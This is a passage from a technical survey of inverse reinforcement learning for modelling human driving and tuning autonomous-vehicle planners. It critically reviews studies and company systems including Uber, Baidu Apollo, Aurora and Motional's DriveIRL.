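- Sampling-based methods generate a limited set of candidate trajectories for each clip and assume that the driver chose among them.

With $M$ candidates $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_M$, the sampled version of the model is

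$$P(\tau) \approx \frac{e^{-c(\tau)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-c(\tau_i)}}.$$

The gradient is still the observed features minus the expected ones, but the expectation now covers only the candidates.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, compared three ways of fitting cost functions to the trajectories of cars crossing a roundabout with little traffic. Fitting took six minutes with sampled candidate trajectories, an hour with a quadratic approximation and 30 hours with repeated optimisation. The sampling method also predicted withheld trajectories most accurately, with an average error of 0.21 metres, compared with 0.23 and 0.29 metres for the other two methods.

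### How the candidates change the weights

A sampler's choice of candidates changes the learned weights, just as counting two parallel streets as separate routes changed the airport driver's weights. Suppose the only feature is a driver's hardest braking in each clip, which averages 0.5 m/s². If the sampler generates three candidates, with hardest braking of 0, 1 and 2 m/s², matching that average requires a weight of 0.83. If it instead generates seven candidates, with one at 1 m/s², one at 2 m/s² and five without braking that differ only in their position within the lane, the weight becomes −0.13, and the driver appears to prefer harder braking.

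Statisticians have a standard correction for this. If the sampler generates trajectory $\tau$ with probability density $q(\tau)$, then

$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{e^{-c(\tau_i)}}{q(\tau_i)},$$

so candidates of a kind that the sampler produces often count for less. Wu and colleagues use a different remedy. They divide the space of features into bins and resample until each bin holds roughly the same number of candidates. This cut the average error at the quiet roundabout from 0.26 to 0.21 metres. For cars merging into traffic, it made the recorded trajectories more probable but raised the average error slightly, from 0.067 to 0.072 metres. An even spread over features is also a substantive assumption, since it implies that a driver with no preferences would brake violently as often as gently.

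The choice of sampler can also reduce what the cost function must account for. Wu and colleagues generate only collision-free paths, so their cost function does not need to distinguish safe trajectories from crashes.

### Morning traffic on US-101

Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fitted cost functions to drivers on a 640-metre stretch of a Californian highway, using vehicle tracks extracted from video in the public NGSIM dataset. For each five-second clip, they generated about 30 smooth candidate trajectories by combining up to 11 final speeds with staying in the lane or moving one lane left or right.

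The features cover speed, acceleration, jerk, collisions, the headway in front and behind, and how much the manoeuvre makes other cars brake. Headway $h$ is the time a car would take to cover the gap ahead of it, and the feature used is $e^{-h}$. Increasing the headway from one second to two reduces this feature by 0.23, while going from five to six reduces it by only 0.004. A weighted sum of the features can therefore represent the diminishing benefit of extra headway, which it could not do with a plain distance feature.

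Huang and colleagues fixed the weight on collisions at a large penalty of 10, because this gave more accurate predictions than learning it from the recordings. The size of this penalty is therefore not evidence of how much drivers want to avoid crashes.

For 100 cars, they compared a separate cost function for each driver with one cost function for everybody. The error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions after five seconds:

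| Version of the model | One cost per driver | One cost for all |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2.07 m | 2.68 m |
| No feature for making others brake | 2.20 m | 3.41 m |
| Other cars never react during fitting | 2.15 m | 3.17 m |
| Other cars' motion forecast at test time | 2.32 m | 2.72 m |

A standard pair of hand-written rules for following and changing lanes had an error of 4.50 metres, and assuming constant velocity gave 4.99. These comparisons favour the learned costs, because Huang and colleagues scored the best of the model's three most probable candidates but allowed the other methods only one prediction. However, candidates in the same lane end 2.5 metres apart, so even a perfect choice would often miss by about a metre.

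The advantage of personal costs is also smaller than it looks. The researchers cut each car's 50 to 70 seconds on camera into 50 five-second clips and randomly chose 35 for training. The clips total 250 seconds, so they must overlap, and nearly every test clip shares some driving with a training clip. The main test also has the surrounding cars follow their recorded paths unless the candidate gets in their way. Those paths contain hints about what the driver did. For example, a car behind her may slow down because she moved in front of it. When forecasts replace the recorded paths, the advantage shrinks from about 0.6 to 0.4 metres.

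The third row of the table shows how candidate trajectories affect results on real data. When other cars cannot react, many candidate lane changes end in a simulated crash, so the model assigns them almost no probability, although real drivers would have made room. The model then fits its training clips slightly better but predicts new clips worse.

Huang and colleagues report that most drivers put a high weight on headway in front and behind, while the weights on speed, comfort and making others brake vary between drivers. One driver's cost function favours speed over comfort, and the model gives a probability of nearly 75% to the lane change that the driver made to overtake. Another driver's cost function favours comfort, and the model gives a probability of 88% to staying in the lane even though the next lane would be faster. These are plausible descriptions of how the two people drove,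 but the researchers warn that the learned function only ranks the candidate trajectories they generated and may not work as a reward for an agent that chooses its own actions.

### Costs that cannot reproduce the driver

A cost function may be unable to explain what drivers do, whatever its weights. In a 2020 conference paper, Maximilian Naumann and three co-authors studied how well different cost functions can explain and imitate human driving. They found substantial differences between driving scenarios, according to Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink's *A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models for Interaction-aware Automated Vehicles* (2022).

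For a more demanding test, Siebinga and colleagues rebuilt a published driver model whose cost has four features: deviation from a preferred speed, position in the lane, closeness to the edge of the road, and closeness to other vehicles. They took 5,581 lane changes to the left from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and fitted separate weights to each using Levine and Koltun's approximation.

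Fitting failed for 2,302 of them. In nearly all the failures, the algorithm was apparently moving toward weights that rewarded drivers for deviating from their preferred speed, which the researchers had set to the highest speed recorded for that car. This resembles the negative weights that Obermayer and Muckler found in 1965, and a poorly chosen feature may again be the cause.

For the other 3,279, the researchers put a simulated car in the same scene, gave it perfect knowledge of how the other vehicles would move, and let it minimise the cost it had learned from that very lane change:

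| Outcome | Share of simulated cars |
|---|---|
| Changed lane | 40.2% |
| Hit another vehicle | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the vehicle ahead | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

All of the human drivers changed lanes without a collision. The simulated cars that did change lanes left an average gap of 0.85 seconds to the vehicle ahead, compared with 1.05 seconds for the humans.

Many of the crashes have the same explanation. A driver who pulls out into a busy left lane to avoid a collision enters an area where the cost function penalizes closeness to other vehicles. The shape of that area is fixed, so the method can fit her choice only by giving closeness a low weight. With that weight, staying in its lane has the lowest cost for the simulated car, and it eventually runs into the vehicle ahead.

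A different cost function might still explain lane changes. Some of the failures probably occur because the model plans only a fifth of a second ahead, during which a car at the average recorded speed travels about six metres. Siebinga and colleagues blame the features more than the weights or the amount of data, and recommend using features that drivers are known to respond to, such as the time left before a collision.

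The average distance errors on US-101 are a couple of metres, and a predicted path that far from the driver's real one could mean a crash with a car in the next lane. The errors alone are therefore not enough to judge whether the predicted manoeuvres were safe.

### More than one cost function

The differences between drivers on US-101 suggest learning a distribution of cost functions instead of a single one. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, tried this on 270 trajectories from roundabouts in Germany and the United States. Their cost functions use only acceleration, jerk and deviation from a desired speed. To predict a new car's motion, they choose a cost function from drivers who moved similarly to how the car has moved so far.

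A single cost function for all drivers had an average error of 9.91 metres. Grouping the drivers into three clusters, each with its own cost function, reduced the error to 8.67 metres. Fitting a cost function to each training trajectory and averaging those of the 19 most similar trajectories reduced it to 6.46 metres.

Averaging over the 19 most similar trajectories helped with real drivers. In artificial data, where each simulated driver followed a known cost exactly, using only the single most similar trajectory gave the best predictions. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to measurement noise and sparse data. This suggests that the weights fitted to one real trajectory are too unreliable to describe its driver.

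They also generated new motion from the clusters' cost functions and showed videos of it to ten students with a technical background in autonomous driving. The students judged whether each driver seemed to be tracking a desired speed, minimising acceleration or showing no preference, and their answers matched the clusters well. So the learned cost functions produce visible differences in style. But the students judged generated motion, so their answers are not evidence of what the recorded drivers wanted.

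*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning* (2021) applies the same idea to a single driver, learning a distribution of cost functions from that driver's demonstrations. The distribution can represent someone who is patient on one stretch of road and hurried on the next. But a cost function resembles a stable preference less as it is allowed to vary more freely from moment to moment.

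In *A hierarchical behavior prediction framework at signalized intersections*, Yang, Zhang and Liu (2021) adjust an average cost function to each driver in real time. They again used NGSIM data, this time for cars approaching a yellow light. A parameter $\lambda$ multiplies the progress features and $1-\lambda$ multiplies the smoothness feature, and the system keeps updating $\lambda$ to the value that best fits the car's motion so far. Its average prediction error over three seconds was 0.85 metres, compared with 1.75 metres for a model that assumes constant speed and heading.

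However, this system has separate weights for drivers who stop and drivers who go, and a different kind of model predicts which set applies. Its predictions were right 91% of the time, against 83% for a rule that drivers go whenever they can make it. Drivers weigh a delay against the risk of being caught by a red light when they choose whether to stop, but the cost functions describe only how they carry out that choice.

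### Scoring candidates by how others respond

Whether a lane change is a good idea depends on what the car behind would do. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, therefore give each candidate its own forecast of the surrounding traffic. The system works in three steps:

1. It generates 10 to 30 candidate trajectories from combinations of lanes and final speeds.
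2. For each candidate, a neural network predicts three possible futures for the other road users, with a probability for each.
3. A weighted sum of features, including headway and predicted collisions, gives each candidate a cost. The maximum entropy model turns the costs into probabilities.

At a junction without signals, for instance, the network predicts that another car will go first if the candidate yields, and will wait if the candidate drives on.

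The researchers tested the system on 2,246 urban scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The closest of its three most probable candidates ended an average of 2.78 metres from the recorded position after five seconds. A neural network that scored the same candidates directly had an error of 2.91 metres, so using the readable weighted sum did not reduce accuracy. Learned weights did much better than weights an expert had tuned by hand, but maximum margin learning did almost as well as maximum entropy learning. Forecasts conditioned on the candidate gave better plans than forecasts that ignored it, and these plans were about as good as those based on the other vehicles' recorded future motion.

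That last comparison is limited because a recorded future shows how others responded to what the driver did, not how they would have responded to the other candidates. The network has to learn those responses from other scenes, where it may confuse cause and effect. Drivers often pull out because another car is already slowing for them. A network trained on such scenes can learn that pulling out makes others slow down, and a planner that relies on it may pull out in front of a car that won't yield. Huang and colleagues show a case of the opposite error, in which the predicted vehicles don't react to an unusual plan and collide with the car following it. They tested the system only in open loop, which can't show how either problem would affect driving on the road.

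It is also unclear whose preferences this cost function describes. The researchers trained it only on the vehicle labelled as the self-driving car in the dataset, because its tracks contain no aggressive or unsafe behaviour. They call these demonstrations human driving, but some may come from Waymo's software or from professional drivers following company rules. Cautious demonstrations are sensible for building a planner, but the resulting weights can't show how ordinary drivers balance speed against risk.

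### Whether the weights agree

The cleanest comparison comes from Wu and colleagues, who used one method on two roundabouts, one with cars driving freely and one with cars merging into traffic. They set the weight on acceleration to one:

| Feature | Driving freely | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration or braking | 1 | 1 |
| Jerk | 0.363 | 0.007 |
| Deviation from the speed limit | 0.140 | 0.102 |
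| Sideways acceleration | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Closeness to the other car | – | 0.007 |
| Arriving at the crossing point together | – | 0.022 |

The relative weight on speed is similar in both settings, but the weight on jerk is about 50 times smaller when merging. Wu and colleagues conclude that drivers pay less attention to jerk when they interact with others. This may be true, but the fitting method could also produce this pattern. Jerk and acceleration tend to rise together, and the method penalizes the absolute size of the weights, which often shrinks the weight on one of two correlated features almost to zero.

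The weights also differ in units, because the researchers divide each feature by its largest value in the dataset. A single violent manoeuvre that sets a feature's largest value therefore changes that feature's weight. If the largest jerk value is four times higher at one roundabout than at the other, drivers with identical preferences will have a jerk weight four times higher there.

Predictions transferred to new roads better than this instability suggests. When Wu and colleagues applied the merging weights to roads with a different layout, the average error rose only from 0.066 to 0.072 metres. For free driving, it rose from 0.21 to 0.74 metres. With a neural-network cost function, it rose from 3.73 to 46.70 metres, though 80 training trajectories were probably too few to train the network.

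Comparing studies is even harder because their features differ. The US-101 model rewards speed, the roundabout model penalises deviation from the speed limit, and the highD model penalises deviation from the driver's own top speed. However, a feature for inconveniencing others improved the fit on US-101, and a similar courtesy feature did so for 153 lane changes on another Californian highway in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018). These results support including such a feature, but not any particular weight for it. In a doctoral thesis, Rosbach replaces constant weights with a neural network trained to predict a different reward function for each situation.

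Drivers would be easier to compare if researchers reported trade-offs in physical units, such as how much speed a driver gives up for another tenth of a second of headway. Researchers would also need to record the same people on different roads and days. The US-101 cameras followed each car for about a minute during one morning rush hour, which is too short to tell whether a driver who kept small gaps usually prefers them or was late for work that day.

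## Learned cost maps and trajectory ranking in company planners

The planner in a company's self-driving car has to choose a trajectory several times a second, and any cost function that reliably picks good ones will do, even if it doesn't explain why a driver kept a small gap. But the planner must work from the car's own sensors, whereas the studies of roundabouts and highways began with ready-made tracks of every vehicle in view.

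### Costs from laser scans

A planner can learn a cost map, a grid that gives each patch of ground its own cost. In *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) at Oxford learned one from recordings of 13 people driving a modified golf cart along footpaths and cycle lanes in Milton Keynes over a year. The cart carried two lidars, which measure distances with laser beams. The researchers divided a 25-metre square of ground into 10,000 cells and computed three numbers for each: the average height of the laser points, how much the heights varied, and whether the lidars could see the cell. A neural network turned these numbers into a cost for every cell. They trained it with the deep maximum entropy method that Wulfmeier and colleagues had tested on artificial grids.

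They compared the learned map with the hand-made cost function their vehicles used at the time. This function treats cells with large height differences as obstacles, widens each obstacle by the vehicle's radius, and avoids ground the scanners can't see. The learned map predicted the drivers' paths more accurately, as expected, since it was trained to do so.

A second test is more relevant to planning. The researchers mixed human-driven trajectories with artificial ones that hit obstacles, and used each cost map to sort them. They set the threshold for the learned map so strictly that no artificial collision passed. At that setting, the learned map wrongly rejected 21% of the driven trajectories, compared with 44% for the hand-made function. Because they chose the threshold to exclude every collision, the fact that none passed is not evidence of safety. The 25,000 trajectories are about 15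 metres long, so they add up to roughly 375 kilometres, but the drivers covered only a little more than 120. The trajectories must therefore overlap a great deal, and a random split puts much of the same ground in both training and test sets, which makes the test less independent.

The learned map also worked better with a faulty sensor. When one lidar was tilted by one degree, the hand-made function produced phantom obstacles in front of the cart and rejected 97% of the driven trajectories. The learned map rejected 53%, which is poor but leaves the cart able to move. Wulfmeier and colleagues explain that drivers had often crossed ground that looked like the phantom obstacles but had never crossed a real wall. Like the learned reward for the gate in Nottingham, these costs partly correct for errors in the input and have little to do with drivers' preferences.

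The map covers only fixed surroundings. The researchers removed pedestrians from the scans, and another part of the planner chooses a speed that avoids them.

### Ground that nobody drove on

Maximum entropy training provides no information about cells that neither the driver nor the model's predicted paths reach, so the costs of those cells depend on how the network generalises. Drivers also tend to keep to the middle of a path, which blurred the edges of obstacles in the learned maps.

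Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016), in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, first trained a network to reproduce a hand-made cost map, which supplies a target for every cell, and then refined the network with IRL. The refined map predicted driving better than a map learned from scratch and made fewer mistakes in classifying trajectories as drivable.

The hand-made rule rejects slopes because their heights vary too much, and accepts some stairs because their heights vary little enough. In example scenes, the refined map corrected both errors, treating the slope as drivable and the stairs as an obstacle. These scenes don't show how often the map gets such cases right. A later journal article, *Large-scale cost function learning for path planning using deep inverse reinforcement learning*, also presents this refinement of a hand-made map.

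All the learned maps also contained obstacles that weren't there, starting about 13 metres from the vehicle. The recorded trajectories were only about that long. The model explored the ground beyond them, and training raised the cost of that ground because no recorded trajectory reached it. The high cost is therefore not evidence that drivers prefer to avoid those areas. Wulfmeier and colleagues present the effect as a convenient way to set how far ahead the planner relies on its sensors.

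### Uber's neural motion planner

A place that is free now may have a car in it two seconds later, so a planner needs a cost for each place at each moment. *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner of this kind that Uber's self-driving group first presented in 2019. The planner's inputs are the last second of lidar scans and a detailed map of lanes, junctions, stop signs and traffic lights.

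A single neural network detects other vehicles, draws a box around each, and forecasts where each will go. It also produces seven cost maps, spaced half a second apart and reaching three seconds ahead. Each map covers about 141 by 80 metres in 20-centimetre cells, so the seven maps together contain nearly two million costs per scene.

The planner then samples trajectories that the car could physically drive. Each follows a straight line, a circular arc or a curve that tightens steadily, at a constant acceleration. The planner looks up the cost of each position, adds the costs together,

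$$c(\tau) = \sum_t c^t(x_t, y_t),$$

and picks the trajectory with the lowest total.

Nobody can say what the right cost is for each of two million cells, so Zeng and colleagues use a form of maximum margin planning. Let $\hat c^t$ be the cost at the human driver's position at moment $t$, and $c_i^t$ the cost at the position of sampled alternative $i$. The loss for one scene is

$$\max_i \sum_t \big[\hat c^t - c_i^t + d_i^t + \gamma_i^t\big]_+,$$

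where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The term $d_i^t$ is the distance in metres between the two positions. The term $\gamma_i^t$ is a fixed penalty that applies when the alternative breaks a traffic rule at that moment, for example by hitting a vehicle or moving off before a light turns green. An alternative that is three metres from the human's position must therefore cost at least three more at that moment, or $3 + \gamma$ more if it also hits a car. The maximum means that each update corrects only the alternative that violates these margins most.

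Zeng and colleagues trained the planner on 5,000 recorded scenarios from several North American cities and tested it on 1,000 others. The table gives the results for three-second plans:

| Planner | Distance from the human's position | Plans that hit a vehicle | Plans that cross a solid yellow line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from the car's past motion | 2.03 m | 1.81% | 6.73% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.92 m | 1.72% | 5.38% |
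| Rule for following the lane and the car ahead | 2.80 m | 2.39% | 0.64% |
| Hand-made cost map | 2.99 m | 2.21% | 5.02% |
| Learned cost maps | 2.35 m | 0.78% | 2.99% |

Resemblance to human driving was a poor measure of safety in this comparison. Behaviour cloning stayed closest to the human driver but hit other vehicles more than twice as often as the planner with learned cost maps. Even extrapolation, which uses no information from outside the car, stayed closer to the human than that planner did.

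The comparison with hand-made costs is of limited value because the hand-made map has only three levels: 0 for road the car could take, 255 for detected vehicles and 100 for everything else. A company would tune its costs far more carefully. The test is also open-loop, so other vehicles can't brake for the car.

Zeng and colleagues also trained a version of the planner without the penalty $\gamma$ for breaking traffic rules. Its collision rate was 1.40% instead of 0.78%, so about two thirds of the advantage over cloning disappeared. Much of the planner's collision avoidance therefore comes from a rule that engineers wrote into the loss rather than from the human trajectories.

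Later planners changed parts of this design. *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020) learns a cost map from cameras alone. It replaces the margin loss with the maximum entropy approach, raising the probability of the expert's trajectory among about 1,000 fixed templates. Engineers therefore don't have to choose a margin.

In the earlier Uber planner, separate branches of the network produce the vehicle forecasts and the cost maps, so the planner could in principle detect a car and still assign a low cost to the space it occupies. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020) addresses this possible inconsistency by predicting which parts of the road different kinds of road user will occupy and using those predictions explicitly as costs. Sadat and colleagues tested the new planner in closed-loop simulation and on recorded driving, and report that it imitated people better and produced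 much safer trajectories than existing planners.

### What a sum over places leaves out

An additive cost map assigns a cost to being somewhere at a certain moment, regardless of how the car got there. This prevents it from expressing a general preference for smooth driving. Consider two plans along the same lane, described by the distance covered after one, two and three seconds:

- Plan A covers 10, 20 and 30 metres, at a steady speed.
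- Plan B covers 9, 20 and 33 metres, gaining speed evenly.

Both smooth plans are at 20 metres after two seconds, so the planner could swap their endings. One new plan reaches 10, 20 and 33 metres, with a sudden burst of speed at the end. The other reaches 9, 20 and 30 metres, speeding up and then slowing down. Together, these two jerky plans use the same cells as the two smooth ones, so the two pairs have the same total cost. No cost map can therefore give both smooth plans a lower cost than both jerky ones.

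Uber's planner reduces this problem by sampling only plans with constant acceleration, which rules out jerky ones. But because all the sampled plans are smooth, the learned cost contains little information about how much drivers value smoothness.

Cost maps have a similar problem with following distance. A position 20 metres behind a lorry is comfortable at 5 metres per second and dangerous at 30, but the map assigns the same cost there to any two plans that pass through it at the same moment, whatever their speeds. The map also can't represent how other drivers would respond to a particular plan, because the network computes the costs before the planner considers any trajectory. Huang and colleagues avoid this by forecasting traffic separately for each candidate trajectory, which requires running a prediction many times.

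The individual costs are also ambiguous, because only differences between cells at the same moment have meaning. Every plan occupies exactly one cell at each moment, so adding 50 to all the costs in the two-second map raises every total by 50 and changes no choice. Zeng and colleagues limit costs to between −1,000 and 1,000, partly to prevent this kind of drift. A picture of the map can still help an engineer find out which areas the planner treated as passable.

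### Tuning Apollo's costs by ranking

Baidu took a more conventional approach with Apollo, its self-driving platform. In *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Xia and colleagues (2018) kept the existing planner and automated the slow tuning of its cost function. Engineers had previously needed thousands of simulated or real driving scenarios to judge a single set of parameters.

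Their main example is choosing the speed along a path the planner has already fixed. A small neural network converts 21 features into a reward at each of 18 moments over the next eight seconds. The features include speed, acceleration, jerk, the speed limit and the distance to the nearest obstacle, so the reward can account for smoothness, which an additive cost map can't. The trajectory's total reward is a weighted sum of the 18 rewards, and the weights are also learned.

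The training works by comparison:

1. Take a moment from a recording of an expert driver, with the positions of nearby obstacles.
2. Generate random trajectories that start from the same situation.
3. Score the human trajectory and a random one with two identical copies of the network, an arrangement called a Siamese network.
4. Adjust the network so that the human trajectory scores higher. Pairs in the wrong order count in full, while pairs already in the right order have only 5% as much influence.

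Comparing trajectories within a scene matters because scenes differ. A good driver in heavy traffic may brake harder than a random trajectory would require on an empty motorway. Pooling all the scenes can make this difference in traffic look like a preference for braking. Fan and colleagues assume only that human trajectories rank near the top on average, which is much weaker than assuming that each one is optimal.

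The weak point is the use of random speed profiles for comparison. They are usually easy to tell from human driving, so most comparisons provide little information about the finer choices between two sensible profiles. The volume of data is also less impressive because neighbouring frames must be almost identical. Fan and colleagues used 718 million frames from somewhat more than 1,000 hours of driving, which is up to about 200 frames per second.

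They tested the result in more than 3,400 simulated cases of about two minutes each. For comparison, they trained the same kind of reward with a classifier that labels trajectories as human or random without pairing them by scene:

| Measure | Ranking within each scene | Classifier across scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Free of collisions | 100% | 100% |
| Within the speed limit | 100% | 99.49% |
| Forward acceleration within its limit | 99.33% | 86.80% |
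| Forward jerk within its limit | 97.77% | 71.20% |
| Sideways acceleration within its limit | 99.97% | 99.97% |
| Sideways jerk within its limit | 82.77% | 82.57% |

Ranking within scenes produced much smoother changes of speed. The sideways measures hardly differed, as expected from a method that adjusts speed along a fixed path. Neither reward led to a collision, so the collision figures can't show that one is safer. The planner has constraints besides the learned reward, and these may have prevented collisions in both cases.

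The table supports ranking over classification, but it doesn't show that either improves on careful manual tuning. It includes no comparison with the hand-tuned cost function that the method is meant to replace, which is the comparison that matters most to an engineer.

Fan and colleagues also state that cars using the tuned reward drove more than 25,000 miles on roads between April and July 2018 with "good performance". They give no figures for interventions, comfort or near misses, so this claim, unlike the measured simulation results, is only a company's assessment of its own system.

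### Aurora's proposer and ranker

Aurora, which makes self-driving systems for lorries, has given the clearest account of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in a commercial product. Drew Bagnell, one of its founders, co-wrote the original papers on maximum margin planning and maximum entropy IRL. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, describes a "proposer-ranker" design. Many times per second, one part of the system proposes a broad set of trajectories and another part assigns a cost to each. The lorry follows the one with the lowest cost until the next round.

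The proposer generates only trajectories that a lorry can physically drive. Aurora fits the ranker's costs mainly to recordings of expert drivers, using the maximum entropy model.

Demonstrations are least useful in rare emergencies. Few drivers have met a car coming the wrong way down an interstate, and those who have may have reacted badly. Aurora therefore adds fixed rules, which it calls invariants. For example, the lorry must not leave the roadway, and it must not avoid one expected collision by causing another. Motional's Las Vegas planner similarly combines a learned scorer with hand-written checks.

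Fixed rules also override bad habits learned from drivers. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, notes that people commonly roll through stop signs. A cost function that accurately predicted human drivers would favour rolling stops. Aurora instead writes clear legal requirements into the system, such as stopping at red lights, and uses learning for matters of judgement, such as how quickly to slow down after another driver cuts in.

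For situations that are too rare to record but too subtle for a rule, Aurora uses preference labels. Annotators look at simulated situations and say which behaviour is better. Bagnell doesn't give the formula that Aurora uses to learn from these labels, but the standard one is the maximum entropy model with just two candidates:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{-c(A)}}{e^{-c(A)} + e^{-c(B)}}.$$

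If an annotator prefers A in 90% of similar cases, the formula implies that B's cost is about 2.2 higher than A's. Unlike trajectories, the labels record what someone thinks a lorry should do, including in situations where that person might drive badly. A reward fitted to both labels and trajectories combines observed habits with considered judgements. This is sensible for control, but the result cannot be read as the preferences of any actual driver.

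This division of labour appears to be common. Hu and colleagues find in their review that learning-based planners mostly handle higher-level decisions, with conventional methods underneath as a safety layer.

Bagnell's two articles describe the design but don't measure how much the learned ranking contributes. In *AI Transparency* (2024), he says that Aurora built and extensively tested systems that go directly from sensors to vehicle commands, and became convinced that engineers need to be able to inspect a system's intermediate predictions. He says the largest improvements have usually come from better data rather than more sophisticated learning techniques. He also reports that Aurora simulated fatal collisions involving tractor-trailers between Dallas and Houston from 2018 to 2022, and concluded that its system would have avoided all of them. That claim is about the whole system, and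 Aurora designed and judged the simulations itself.

Aurora has since put the system on the road without drivers. According to its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Aurora launched the first driverless commercial trucking operations on US public roads in 2025 and passed 250,000 driverless miles in January 2026. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) puts the total at 440,000 miles as of June. In July, FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reported that the manufacturer Roush aimed to be building Aurora-equipped trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026.

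These miles are evidence that a system whose design included learned rewards has reached commercial use, which the Uber and Baidu papers could not provide. They don't measure how much of the driving quality comes from those rewards, because the sensors, forecasts and fixed rules also contributed. To judge that, readers would need Aurora to publish a comparison between the learned ranker and a hand-tuned one with everything else unchanged.

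### Rewards for training end-to-end models

The planners described so far use the learned cost to choose a trajectory while the car is driving. The cost can also help train an end-to-end model, which takes sensor data and outputs a trajectory directly. Reinforcement learning can improve such a model by using the learned cost to compute a reward for each trajectory it tries.

That reward may or may not come from human behaviour, and the name of a method is not a reliable guide. Jiang, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *IRL-VLA*, provide a good example. Their system, from Bosch and several Chinese universities, is a vision-language-action model, which adapts a model trained on images and text to produce driving trajectories. Training has three stages:

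1. The model learns to imitate recorded human trajectories.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to score a trajectory from camera images of the scene.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the driving model to earn higher scores, while an imitation term keeps it close to human driving.

Jiang and colleagues say that the second stage uses inverse reinforcement learning. But its training targets are scores from NAVSIM, a driving simulator and benchmark. Hand-written rules in the simulator judge whether a trajectory causes a collision, stays on the drivable area, obeys traffic lights, makes progress, and so on. The reward model learns to predict eight such scores, and combines them with weights taken from the benchmark's own definition. If $r_m$ is the simulator's score on measure $m$ and $\hat r_m$ the network's prediction, the loss adds up the errors

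$$\sum_m w_m \,\lVert \hat r_m - r_m \rVert$$

over all the training trajectories.

This is ordinary supervised learning of a known scoring rule. Human recordings supply some of the trajectories to be scored, but the weights $w_m$, which IRL would normally infer to explain people's choices, are fixed in advance. The network therefore provides no evidence about human preferences, but it is still useful because it can score a trajectory much faster than the simulator can.

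The gain from using it was also small. The table compares the model before and after reinforcement learning:

| Score | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 74.4 | 74.9 |
| Progress | 83.9 | 96.2 |
| No at-fault collision | 98.3 | 96.9 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 92.4 | 91.3 |
| Comfort across successive plans | 76.0 | 72.4 |

The model made much more progress along its route, but its scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable area fell. Its shortfall from a perfect collision score nearly doubled, from 1.7 to 3.1 points. There were only 136 evaluation scenes, so a handful of them could account for either this increase or the half-point overall improvement.

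The overall gain also depended on how strongly the imitation term constrained the model. Jiang and colleagues tried three weights. The middle one produced the 74.9 in the table, while the other two gave 73.9 and 73.4, both worse than imitation alone. They call the evaluation closed-loop, but other road users in NAVSIM don't react to the car, so the evaluation can't show whether the extra progress comes from pushing into gaps that real drivers would close.

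Waymo also uses explicit rules and representations to evaluate driving. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) states that its model represents objects and road layout in a structured form, which provides "strong verifiable feedback signals". A computer can check whether a planned trajectory overlaps another vehicle's predicted position without inferring it from how people drive. It is harder to check whether a driver would rather wait four seconds or make the car behind her brake. A reward model trained only on simulator scores will reproduce the benchmark designers' choices about such trade-offs.

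## Evidence from road tests in Las Vegas

Motional, the self-driving unit of Hyundai Motor Group, has published road results for a planner with and without its learned trajectory scorer, a comparison that is missing for Aurora. The results come from two rounds of experiments in Las Vegas. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) introduced a planner called DriveIRL. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) changed how DriveIRL proposes trajectories, then tested four planners over more than 500 miles.

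### Generate, check, score

DriveIRL receives a map, a route and the tracked positions of other road users. It then plans in three steps:

1. It generates candidate trajectories along the route, usually 50 to 150 of them. Their accelerations range from hard braking at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 1.5 m/s², and any that start off the lane's centre curve back towards it.
2. A safety filter removes candidates that could lead to a collision.
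3. A neural network with about 88,700 parameters scores the rest, and the car follows the one with the highest score.

Engineers wrote the first two steps by hand, so only the scoring comes from human driving.

For each candidate, the filter assumes that the car follows it for one second and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², while all other vehicles brake at 3.5 m/s². It rejects the candidate if the car would come within 1.5 metres of the vehicle ahead. If both vehicles are travelling at 10 metres per second, the one in front would stop in about 14 metres and Motional's car in about 34, including the first second and the time its brakes take to build up. The filter therefore rules out holding that speed at any gap below about 21 metres, or two seconds. Drivers in Motional's recordings sometimes keep a gap of less than 1.7 seconds, so the filter forbids some ordinary human driving.

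A plan that passes the filter always leaves the car a way to stop, as long as the other vehicles behave as the filter assumes. They may brake harder than that, since a car in an emergency can brake at about twice the assumed 3.5 m/s². *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) reviews such checks on autonomous systems more broadly.

### Training the scorer

The scorer uses six groups of features: time to collision, the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, the highest jerk, the highest sideways acceleration, speed relative to the limit, and how smoothly the plan continues the car's last second of motion. The network turns each group $i$ into a number $y_i$ between −1 and 1, and the reward is a weighted sum,

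$$r(\tau) = \sum_i w_i\, y_i(\tau).$$

This cost looks as easy to interpret as the older linear ones, but the network lets each $y_i$ depend on the other features too, so a large weight on time to collision does not reflect only the penalty for a shorter time to collision.

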